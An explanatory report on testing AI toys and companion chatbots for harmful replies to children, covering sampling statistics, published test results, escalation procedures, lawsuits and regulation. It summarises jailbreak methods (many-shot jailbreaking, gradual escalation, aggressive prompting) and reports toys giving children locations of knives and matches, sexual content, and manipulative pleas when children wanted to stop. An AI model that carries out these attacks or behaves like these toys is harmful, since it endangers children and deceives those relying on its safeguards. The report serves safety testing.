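Suppose a toy gives bad advice in 5% of the sessions in which someone asks it about matches. A tester who asks about matches in ten sessions has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 59 such sessions.

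| Share of sessions with the fault | Chance that ten sessions miss it | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | About 30,000 |

At half an hour each, 59 sessions take about 30 hours. Testers can cover several questions in one session, but they should vary the order, because one answer may affect the next. They can also play recorded questions to the toy through a loudspeaker, which keeps the wording the same and lets a computer run sessions overnight. With five toys in separate rooms, the 59 sessions would take about six hours.

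One filmed failure proves that a toy can fail, but a clean result means little unless the testers report how many sessions they ran. The BBC, for example, featured a family who heard nothing worrying from an AI toy in a week. If the family had two conversations a day, a fault that occurs in 5% of conversations would have had a 49% chance of not appearing that week. The family's experience still suggests that the toy doesn't constantly say alarming things in ordinary play, which a test with provocative questions can't show.

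### What testers have heard from AI toys

| Tester and date | Toys | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG, November 2025 | Four bought, three testable | Kumma said where to find knives and discussed sex at length |
| PIRG, December 2025 | Follow-up including Alilo's bunny | The bunny gave sexually explicit answers |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 | 27% of outputs were inappropriate for children |
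| BBC, November 2026 | Doubao and Grem | Doubao gave a suicide-crisis reply to an unrelated question |
| NBC News, November 2026 | Several, including Contixo's plush cat | The cat described massacres and sexual violence |
| PIRG, November 2026 | Seven | Alilo's bunny and GoLabs' panda failed; Kumma did much better |

In their 2025 test, Murray and colleagues asked AI toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. Kumma gave locations for all of these except guns. Miko 3, with the user's age set to 5, gave a location for plastic bags and suggested looking for matches "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace". Curio's rocket, Grok, gave a location only for plastic bags. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested.

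Some of Kumma's answers are hard to score. When a tester asked where the knives were, the bear suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and said to ask an adult for help. Two raters could easily disagree about this reply, so the rubric should state in advance whether a warning makes up for giving the information. For a toy that talks to small children, it probably shouldn't, because a four-year-old may remember the drawer and forget the warning.

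Kumma's sexual conversations are the strongest evidence in the 2025 test. In one, a tester said they had heard that "kink" was a way of showing affection on a date. The bear listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In longer conversations, it introduced and described sexual role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to use the word "kink" or ask the same questions, but they object that the toy kept adding to an adult subject once it came up.

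The choice of model also affected the answers. When Kumma ran on a model made by the French company Mistral, it gave numbered instructions for lighting a match. So a test of the default settings doesn't cover everything a family might hear.

Murray and colleagues also tested how the toys reacted when a tester wanted to stop. Miko 3 sometimes accepted this, but once it made a scared face, shook its body from side to side and suggested another activity. When a tester said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery-rhyme video. Curio's Grok answered one goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. A filter for sex or violence would not catch any of this. Automated monitors are also poor at detecting manipulation, so outside testers are among the few people likely to notice it.

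### The second round of PIRG tests

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Alilo's bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, gave advice on safe words and padded cuffs and offered to help look for plastic bags.

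The bunny had also failed a PIRG test in December 2025. Two failures almost a year apart suggest a lasting fault rather than a single bad conversation.

In 2026 Kumma did better, cutting off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. This is good evidence of progress, but its strength depends on the number of long sessions tested. If the old fault appeared in half of them, five clean sessions would be fairly convincing, because a fault that common would have only a 3% chance of being missed. But if the fault now appears in 5% of sessions, five sessions would miss it 77% of the time. Kumma may also run a different model from the one PIRG tested in 2025, so the improvement can't be credited to better filters alone.

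Another toy in the 2026 test, a robotic pet called the Ropet Kamomo, listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on, as Curio's Grok did. The Ropet also took photos of a researcher while in Minor Mode, which its maker says prevents new photos. Testers could check that claim by turning on the setting and watching what the toy did, and a buyer can check any safety setting listed on the box the same way.

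### Mishearing, atrocities and a figure of 27%

Some of the oddest failures were replies about a harm that the question hadn't raised. Doubao gave its suicide-crisis reply while a BBC Wales reporter was asking how babies are made. Stan writes that it apparently misheard her question about the word "sexual" and replied, "I can't help with killing you." When she said she hadn't mentioned self-harm, it apologised.

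The toy seems to have misheard the question, and Doubao's answer might have been reasonable for the words it picked up. The fault was probably in the speech recognition, so typing the same question into the underlying model would not have revealed it. Miko 3 makes such faults easier to spot because its screen shows the words it heard.

NBC's most serious finding concerned Contixo's AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised by its maker for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" from age three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that the toy described mass killings and rape in the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the massacre of Polish prisoners by Soviet soldiers, and that it defined gang rape. Other toys in the test switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple".

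Second-hand reports don't make clear how hard NBC's testers had to press the toy for its answers. In that first article, the cat "eagerly" describes atrocities, while Tangermann (2026) writes in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that it could be "easily coaxed" into doing so. A nine-year-old who has heard the word "Rohingya" on the news might ask about it, but a three-year-old won't. To judge the risk, a parent needs to see the testers' questions as well as the toy's answers.

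The Common Sense Media test is the only one of the six with a headline percentage. Its researchers combined scripted questions with free play and judged 27% of the replies inappropriate under the organisation's own rubric for age-appropriateness. Those replies included content about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role-play, along with risky advice. The precision of the 27% figure depends on how many replies the researchers rated. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 19% to 36% with 100 replies, or about 24% to 30% with 1,000. The real uncertainty is larger because replies from the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

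The 27% also depends on the mix of questions. If testers had spent twice as long on harmless play, the share would probably have been lower even though the toys were the same. The figure is therefore a poor basis for comparing these toys with others unless testers ask the others the same questions. It also combines three products, so it is not a score for any one of them.

Test results for Curio's toys varied with the tester's approach. Murray and colleagues found that Curio's Grok stayed within its limits even in longer sessions. The BBC found that Grem, another Curio toy, referred sensitive questions, such as how to run away from home, to adults. But Murray and colleagues also mention a New York Times article in which the reporter's friend used more aggressive prompting and got a Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns. Together, these results suggest that Curio's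 filter handles a child's direct questions fairly well and a determined adult's less well.

### Why guardrails weaken in long conversations

At the start of a conversation, most of the text a language model reads before replying is the maker's instructions. That share shrinks as the conversation grows, unless the maker's software shortens the conversation or repeats the instructions. If the instructions are 300 words long and each exchange adds 60 words, an hour with an exchange every 20 seconds adds more than 10,000 words. The instructions then make up less than 3% of the text, and the rest can also influence the reply.

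In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots instructions to follow and had them talk to each other. The chatbots drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to the models giving less weight to the start of a conversation as it gets longer.

A model can also pick up bad behavior from the conversation itself. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more of these a prompt contained, up to 256, the more likely the model was to answer another. A child won't paste in hundreds of fake exchanges, but a toy's own replies may have a milder version of the same effect. Once Kumma has given tips on kissing, that reply is part of the text it processes before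 its next one, and may act as an example to follow.

Small steps can lead a model to produce content it would normally refuse. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a deliberate attack that starts with harmless questions and asks for slightly more each time, referring back to the model's last answer. The attack worked on several leading models of the time and needed only a few turns, so the direction of a conversation matters more than how long it lasts. A curious ten-year-old who keeps asking "what's that?" could take a similar path by accident.

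All three studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the problem still occurs in products. PIRG saw it in two toys in November 2026, and many of the CompanionSafe role-plays became unsafe only after several replies.

A toy's design can limit the damage. In its normal mode, Miko 3 didn't appear to remember anything between prompts. A tester told it that his favourite colour was blue, then asked what his favourite colour was and got no answer. This makes it a dull companion, but each question is effectively the first of a new conversation, so nothing can build up. A maker that wants its toy to remember more could repeat the safety instructions just before each reply, keep only the latest few exchanges, and start afresh when the subject changes. Testers can't see which of these methods a toy uses, but they can measure the result by comparing early and late questions.

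### Companion apps and voice assistants

The same method works for companion apps, where it is easier because the testers can copy the text. For *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults talk to 50 Character.AI characters for 50 hours, on accounts registered to children aged 13 to 17. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions.

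That rate measures how the characters treated these testers. We can't assume it holds for all teenagers, because the groups were looking for harm and chose which characters to talk to. But 50 hours is a long test, and a fault that appears hundreds of times isn't the result of one lucky question. PIRG, too, found that safeguards weakened over time when it tested chatbot "therapists" on Character.AI.

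*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the oldest and best-designed tests of voice assistants. In the study, 54 adults put medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, then said what they would do based on the answers. Experts judged whether those actions could hurt someone. Participants got far enough to choose an action in 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of those 168 (29%), the action could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) in which it could have caused a death.

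This design has a big advantage over the toy tests because it measured what people would do after hearing the answer. A reply can be accurate and still mislead someone who heard only half of it or left out a detail when asking. The results are out of date, because in 2018 these assistants often failed to understand questions, while newer ones use language models and answer nearly everything. Someone should repeat the study with them. A milder version could work for toys. Children with their parents present could hear a few safe but slightly confusing replies and say what they think the toy told them to do.

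### Simulated children

Running fifty-nine sessions by hand is a lot of work that a computer can do easily, so researchers have begun to automate the tests. They use questions written for a child's age, or a second language model that plays the child.

*Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) tests models with 200 single prompts, divided between ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, designed to draw out unsafe replies. People labelled the answers of several well-known models and scored how well each model refused. The study found serious safety failures in situations involving children. Single prompts are good for comparing models, but they can't reveal a guardrail that fails after half an hour of conversation.

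*ChildSafe* (2025) comes closer to real use by having simulated children hold conversations of several turns with the model under test. The simulated children represent four stages of development. The benchmark scores the model's replies on nine aspects of safety, including privacy and emotional support, and weights these aspects differently by age. The models' weaknesses varied with the simulated child's age, so a product that is safe enough for a 12-year-old may be unsafe for a six-year-old.

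Both studies tested models that were available in 2025, and results for the leading models of late 2026 don't appear to be public. A newer model could score better or worse, so a maker shouldn't assume that the old scores apply to it. The scores could still matter for a toy that runs an older model, if its buyer can find out which one.

The larger limitation is that these benchmarks test the model without the toy's speech recogniser, the maker's instructions or the filter. A model that fails could be safe enough inside a well-built toy, and one that passes could still be used in a toy whose speech recogniser mistranscribes "sexual". A language model also writes the simulated children's lines, which may be tidier than the speech of a real four-year-old who changes the subject mid-sentence.

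The maker can fix most of this by connecting a simulated child to its own product, with the real instructions and filter in place, and running thousands of conversations before each update. An outside tester can run a slower version of the same test by playing the simulated child's words to the product through a loudspeaker in a synthetic voice. In both cases people should read a sample of the conversations, since the software that scores them makes mistakes too.

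### How often real children meet the fault

A test measures how often a toy answers a given question badly. The number of children who hear a bad answer also depends on how many ask that question, which only the maker's logs can show.

Suppose 40 children a day ask the hypothetical toy where else they can jump from, and it suggests a dangerous place 20% of the time, or in eight conversations a day. A tester who asks the question in ten sessions, which would probably take a single afternoon, has an 89% chance of catching the fault. The maker's reviewers, reading 200 random conversations a day, would need about 125 days on average to find one of the eight. But the tester couldn't tell whether 40 or 4,000 children ask the question each day. If 4,000 do, 800 children a day would get the bad answer.

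A maker can combine outside tests, which can reveal a fault, with sampled reviews, which can estimate how common it is. When a tester reports a bad reply, the maker can search its logs for similar questions and count them. If it keeps no logs, it will have to assume the fault is common until it learns otherwise.

Tests in which the tester tries to provoke a harmful output are the hardest to interpret. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Because the tester supplied the words, this doesn't show that the toy would suggest jumping unprompted. It does suggest that nothing checked the sentence before the toy spoke it, and an older brother could get the toy to say the same thing to a toddler. The filter should be fixed, but this failure is less serious than a toy suggesting jumping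 out of a window to a six-year-old who only asked for ideas.

Tests in which adults pose as children can understate or overstate how often a toy fails. An adult speaks more clearly than a small child, so the toy will probably mishear less during the test than it would at home. But the adult also knows which subjects make filters fail and can pursue them for an hour, longer than most children would. Testers could get more realistic questions by recording children at ordinary play, with their parents' consent, and asking the toy those questions themselves. No one should test a toy by asking a real child to talk to it about suicide.

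Testers have covered only a small part of the market. Child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, while PIRG's test that month covered seven. Testers may also choose toys that look suspicious or popular, and journalists have more reason to publish a failure than an uneventful test. So we can't conclude from two failures in seven that 29% of AI toys would fail. Most toys on sale may never have been publicly tested, and the lack of bad news about them is not evidence that they are safe.

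### How makers have answered the tests

Makers' replies have mostly been too vague to check. Curio told the BBC that child safety guides its product development. Curio also tells parents in its app that its toys don't discuss violence or other sensitive subjects. But in PIRG's 2025 test, its toy Grok talked to a supposed five-year-old about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, which may be harmless but contradicts that claim.

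OpenAI told PIRG that it gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues note that it's unclear whether toy makers have to use them. After the December 2025 follow-up, OpenAI said it was investigating whether Alilo was using its service, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

The founder of one British maker, Paul Clarke of Play Tech AI, told the BBC that the Doubao result didn't surprise him and that the industry was "crying out" for regulation.

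A useful reply from the company would include the version the testers used, the cause of the problem, and the number of times the company repeated the testers' questions after the repair. Alilo gave none of these details when it told NBC in December 2025 that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". PIRG bought the bunny again the following year, got more sexual advice from it, and concluded that whatever fix Alilo had made was "insufficient".

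## Acting on a flag or a test result

PIRG found faults in Alilo's bunny that only Alilo could repair. Escalation means passing a flag to a person with the authority to act on it, and without it users are not protected, even if the monitor is accurate. For example, Chai and Nomi used software to check at least some users' messages for self-harm. But according to eSafety, neither app directed users to crisis support when it detected self-harm, and neither reported child sexual abuse material to the authorities or to a child protection organisation.

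### Steps, authority and deadlines

A finding can show that a user needs help, that the product has a fault, or both, so the reviewer should check for each every time. A child who tells a toy that she wants to die needs help that day, even if the toy answered perfectly. If a toy suggests jumping from a window, it has a fault even if the child ignored the advice, and other children will encounter it.

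These are suggested limits for a fault that could seriously injure a child:

| Step | Who decides | Longest reasonable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm what the product said | Reviewer on duty | 1 hour |
| Judge how serious it is | The same reviewer, using a written scale | The same hour |
| Contain the fault | Safety manager on call | 3 hours after the flag |
| Warn a family whose child may be in danger | Safety manager on call | 3 hours after the flag |
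| Repair the fault | Head of engineering | Days or weeks, if containment holds |
| Retest | Someone who did not make the repair | Before containment ends |
| Tell other affected families | Safety manager | One week |
| Keep the record | Everyone who takes a step | As each step happens |

The three-hour limit comes from the invented product, which suggests a dangerous place to jump from in eight conversations a day, or one every three hours. If the maker contains the fault within three hours, about one more child will hear the suggestion, compared with about 21 if the flag arrives at 6 pm on Friday and nobody opens it until 9 am on Monday.

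The safety manager must be able to block a topic or switch off the chat without asking anyone, and needs a deputy who can do the same. If the manager first has to persuade the head of sales, three hours will not be enough in the week before Christmas. Removing the block can wait for a meeting, so it makes sense to require two people's agreement.

To confirm a flag, the reviewer reads the whole conversation and checks whether the toy misheard the child. For an outside test, the reviewer asks for the video and the software version, then asks the toy the same questions. A real fault can easily fail to appear in ten attempts, so ten clean results are not a good reason to close the case.

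The maker should rate a reply's severity by what could happen if a child believed it, not by whether a child was hurt. Otherwise it would treat the window suggestion as minor until someone jumped.

### Containing the fault

The narrowest option is to block the topic. About 40 children a day ask the invented toy where else they can jump from. Telling them all to ask a grown-up is a dull answer, but it does so little harm that the maker can block the topic before it has finished confirming the flag. However, a block catches only the wordings it covers, so the toy might still suggest the window to a child who asks for the fastest way down from her bedroom.

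The maker can also go back to an earlier model or system prompt. If version 14 of the prompt caused the fault, restoring version 13 should take minutes, provided the maker kept it and the supplier still offers the same model. The old version may bring back old faults, so the maker should run its seeded tests on it first.

Switching off open-ended chat stops every fault of this kind, but it also ends 200,000 conversations a day. It is the right choice when the harm is serious and nobody knows what triggers it. It is much easier if the toy can still do something without its chatbot, such as play recorded stories. PIRG's researchers found that owners can disable the Miko 3's chatbot entirely, according to Giella.

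Stopping sales is the most visible measure, but it does nothing for families who already own the toy.

### Repairing and retesting

The repair should address the cause. If the prompt's new tone made the toy talk recklessly about heights, the toy may also talk recklessly about water and roads, and blocking the word "jump" would not fix that.

The number of retests needed depends on how common the fault was. Suppose the toy suggested a dangerous place 20% of the time when children asked. If a repair only halved that rate to 10%, the toy would still pass 14 retests in a row about 23% of the time. It takes about 300 clean retests to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and software can run those in an afternoon. With 40 children asking each day, a rate of 1% would still mean a bad answer every two or three days, so the maker should keep searching the log for this question after it lifts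 the block.

Some retests must include conversations of several turns. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI's own test results for GPT-4o, the model that Kumma used by default. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect score with single prompts but scored only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. A maker that retested only with single prompts could therefore approve a repair that fails in ordinary play.

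### Telling families and keeping the record

The maker should first contact the families whose children heard the bad reply, which it can find by searching its log. A maker without a log has to warn every owner. It may not have their addresses, but the shops that sold the toy online usually do. The message should include what the toy said, when it said it, and what the parent should do now. A message that only says "We have improved our safety systems" would not let parents know that their child had heard the bad reply.

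The record should include the time of each step and the name of the person who took it. It should also include decisions not to act and the reasons for them, because a reviewer who dismisses a flag may be wrong. The maker needs to be able to find those cases again, as the review before the Tumbler Ridge shooting shows.

### What the Raine complaint alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. Their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image as he sent it and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The firm says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory also recorded his age.

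According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Raine, although the company used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted text. The complaint also says that in his final conversation with ChatGPT, Raine sent a photo of his preparations for suicide, and the moderation software gave it a self-harm score of 0%.

These are allegations by one side in a lawsuit. If the scores existed at the time, OpenAI had months of warnings. If they come from a later run of the same software on his chat history, they show only what the software could have detected.

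OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This defence may answer the charge that ChatGPT ignored his distress, but it also implies that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, and there is no public indication that anyone at OpenAI knew. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that ChatGPT had no way to alert a person to an imminent risk of self-harm. Raine's parents found the conversations on his devices after his death.

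One reviewer could have read the 23 highest-scoring flagged messages in under half an hour. The difficulty is the number of other users in distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. At five minutes each, reading those conversations would take 12,500 hours a week, or about 310 full-time reviewers, and false flags would add to that. OpenAI has been hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers, so a review team of this size seems feasible.

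The better objection is that human moderation would raise privacy concerns, as Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek, pointed out. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, a second-hand summary, reports that OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. It also reports that OpenAI admitted its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. Not calling the police on a suicidal teenager is defensible, but a trained reviewer could have contacted a parent or a crisis service instead.

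OpenAI's first public reply, in August 2025, was mostly about the model. According to Fortune (2025), the company said GPT-5 had made progress on flattery and emotional reliance. The next month it introduced its alerts to parents, which address the missing step directly but have performed poorly in tests.

The courts may take years to decide who was responsible. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom in late 2026, still learning whether the company can be held legally liable.

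### The review before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. A flag on the killer's messages to ChatGPT did reach human reviewers at OpenAI. The danger was in those messages rather than in a toy's reply, but any maker that reviews flags may face the same kind of decision.

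The basic facts come from a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

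Who made the decision is less certain. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, wrote that employees debated a referral and that the company's leaders decided against one. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that survivors who sued in September also allege a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities.

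The province also asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Perhaps it could have, but the attack came about eight months after the ban, and nobody can know what the police would have found or done. The conversations would help outsiders judge OpenAI's decision, but British Columbia's attorney general says the company refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI says it is cooperating with the police investigation.

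The reviewers may have applied a reasonable rule correctly. Law professor Michael Geist said OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard, and that the company should be more open about its standards (BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). A much lower threshold for alerting the police would send officers to the homes of many people who were writing crime novels or venting.

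OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary explains that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She writes that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

She dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February 2026, which suggests that some of it came before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the criteria changed and got no answer. If they changed before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and it says this one would have met them. A maker that changes its criteria should always recheck the cases it recently closed. This takes little time, since reviewers have already picked out the conversations.

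The ban denied the attacker one account but did nothing to protect anyone the attacker might hurt. OpenAI has promised better detection of returning users, regular checks of its flagging thresholds and a direct contact for Canadian police. Ministers had told the company that if changes didn't come quickly, the government would make them (Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*). CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, objected that OpenAI had not yet provided a plan for keeping its promises, and argued for legal obligations instead.

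### What followed the toy tests

OpenAI, the model supplier, was the first to respond to PIRG's test of Kumma. It told NPR that it had suspended FoloToy, the bear's maker, for violating its policies (Veltman, 2025, *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*). The suspension stopped OpenAI's models from answering through FoloToy's account, but it did not make the bear safe, because Kumma could also run on other companies' models, such as Mistral's. A supplier that cuts off a toy may push it to a model with weaker safeguards.

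FoloToy then suspended sales of all its products, including a panda, a rabbit and a dancing cactus, for what it called an "end-to-end safety audit" (Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended*). The pause protected people who had not yet bought a toy. Including the other characters was sensible because they all appeared to use the same model. FoloToy later resumed sales, and the best evidence that it fixed something is Kumma's much better result in PIRG's 2026 test. The audit alone would be poor evidence, since a company that audits itself can choose what to test and keep the results private.

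Alilo's promised review had no visible result, and the bunny stayed on sale for most of another year. In January 2026, a retailer could have asked Alilo what caused the fault and how many retests the bunny had passed, and stopped selling it until Alilo answered both questions.

Retailers stopped selling Contixo's plush cat in November 2026 after NBC tested it. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to remove children's AI chatbot toys. Amazon had unlisted most of them by early December, according to KQED's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026). The affected brands included Alilo, GoLabs and Contixo, whose toys had failed tests that autumn, and Miko, which told Newsweek that PIRG's 2026 report had named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails.

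Amazon therefore seems to have removed toys by category rather than by test result. This is reasonable when most toys on sale have never been publicly tested, and it covers products that PIRG would have needed years to examine. But a maker with good safeguards gains nothing over one without them unless the new approval process distinguishes between the two. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west*, compares the process to the screening Amazon might use for fire extinguishers and life jackets, but Amazon has not made clear how it will judge a toy's conversation.

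The removal is also incomplete. Fairplay says that it missed a few toys and that AI companions for adults are still on sale, so a parent could buy one of those for a child. Walmart says it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Giella says eBay had not followed Amazon as of the start of December. Removing a listing also does not change what toys already in homes say.

### Who can force a maker to act

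Suppliers and retailers can act within a day because their own contracts give them all the authority they need. They can also reverse their decisions, and they don't have to explain them. Governments are slower, but they can impose duties that a maker can't avoid by switching to another supplier or shop.

Australia has some of the strongest powers over companion apps. Its Age-Restricted Material Codes require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, and either to prevent sexually explicit and similar content or to check users' ages. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to the regulator, eSafety. eSafety's power to demand answers seems to have had some effect already. After receiving its questions, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI changed what they offer in Australia, and Nomi committed to further age checks.

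In the United States, state attorneys general can ask a court to order changes. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. In Canada, British Columbia is suing for an order on how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If a court grants the order, OpenAI's escalation procedure would become a legal duty, but litigation takes too long to contain a fault.

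Product-safety agencies are the usual authority for dangerous toys. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that creates a substantial hazard. This rule works well for a physical defect such as a loose magnet, but it is less clear that a sentence counts as a defect, especially one that the toy says in 20% of conversations on a topic. A maker would still be wise to report a toy that tells children to jump from windows.

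From August 2030, the European Union's new toy safety regulation will require makers to consider digital toys' effects on children's mental health in a safety assessment before sale.

### What California's laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

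From 1 July 2027 the company must also report each year how many times it referred users to a crisis service. In practice it will need logs to count these referrals, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The number will be hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 users of each of two apps express suicidal thoughts. If one app detects and refers 90% of them and the other 40%, they will report 900 and 400 referrals, so the worse app may look safer. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but offers no guidance on which qualify, according to Daily Journal.

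An earlier draft of the law would have been much more useful for oversight because it included two requirements that the final version lacks. Companies would have had to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, which is a count of possibly harmful outputs. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the draft also required regular audits by an independent third party, and companies would have had to publish a summary of the findings.

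The law doesn't cover most voice assistants. It exempts stand-alone speakers that don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce replies likely to cause an emotional response. A speaker that uses a conversational language model and remembers earlier conversations may lose that exemption.

California will ban making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, in a set that also included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). New York has passed a similar five-year ban for toys aimed at children aged 12 and under, which starts on 22 February 2027.

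California's ban doesn't require anyone to recall or monitor toys that families already own, and makers may have less money to look after those toys once sales stop. The definition of a companion chatbot may also leave a gap, because it requires the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The maker of a toy that remembers nothing between prompts, as seemed true of the Miko 3 in its normal mode, might argue that the ban doesn't apply.

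| Rule | Monitoring | Reports of individual incidents | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | For suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No, only yearly totals and protocols | No |
| SB 867 | No | No | No |
| Australian codes, as eSafety summarises them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Amazon's approval process | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Neither Californian law would require a company to tell anyone that its toy had suggested a reckless game involving a window to a six-year-old. SB 243's protocol covers suicide and self-harm, and such a suggestion is probably neither. This may change, because another children's safety bill, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), would amend the section of SB 243 that contains the protocol. The bill passed the state Assembly on 31 August 2026, so companies should check the current text.

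A retailer can set conditions that the laws leave out. Its contract could require the maker to report any dangerous reply within a day of confirming it, pay for a yearly test by an outside laboratory, and keep a named person on call who can switch off the chat. Amazon already requires approval before a brand can sell an AI toy, so it could add these conditions without waiting for a new law.

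## Measuring how long harm goes undetected

Detection latency is the time from the first harmful output of a given kind until someone able to act recognises it. Even if a contract requires a maker to report a dangerous reply within a day of confirming it, children may have been hearing that reply for months by then. This delay is much harder to measure than a company's response time, because usually nobody at the company notices the first harmful output.

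### Six dates to record

A maker should record six dates for every fault. In the invented product, version 14 of the system prompt led the toy to suggest a window to a six-year-old who wanted somewhere to jump from:

| Date | What happens | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | The change that causes the fault goes live | 1 March |
| First harmful output | A user first receives the bad reply | 3 March, as far as anyone knows |
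| First signal | The company receives something that could alert it, even if nobody reads it | 20 March |
| Recognition | Someone able to act understands that there is a fault | 24 March |
| Containment | Users stop receiving the bad reply | 12 March, by accident |
| Verified repair | The product passes enough retests | Not yet |

The detection latency here is 21 days. For the first 17, the company had no indication of the harm, and only better monitoring or having people read more outputs could have shortened that period. For the last four, the father's message was waiting in customer support, a delay that better routing could fix.

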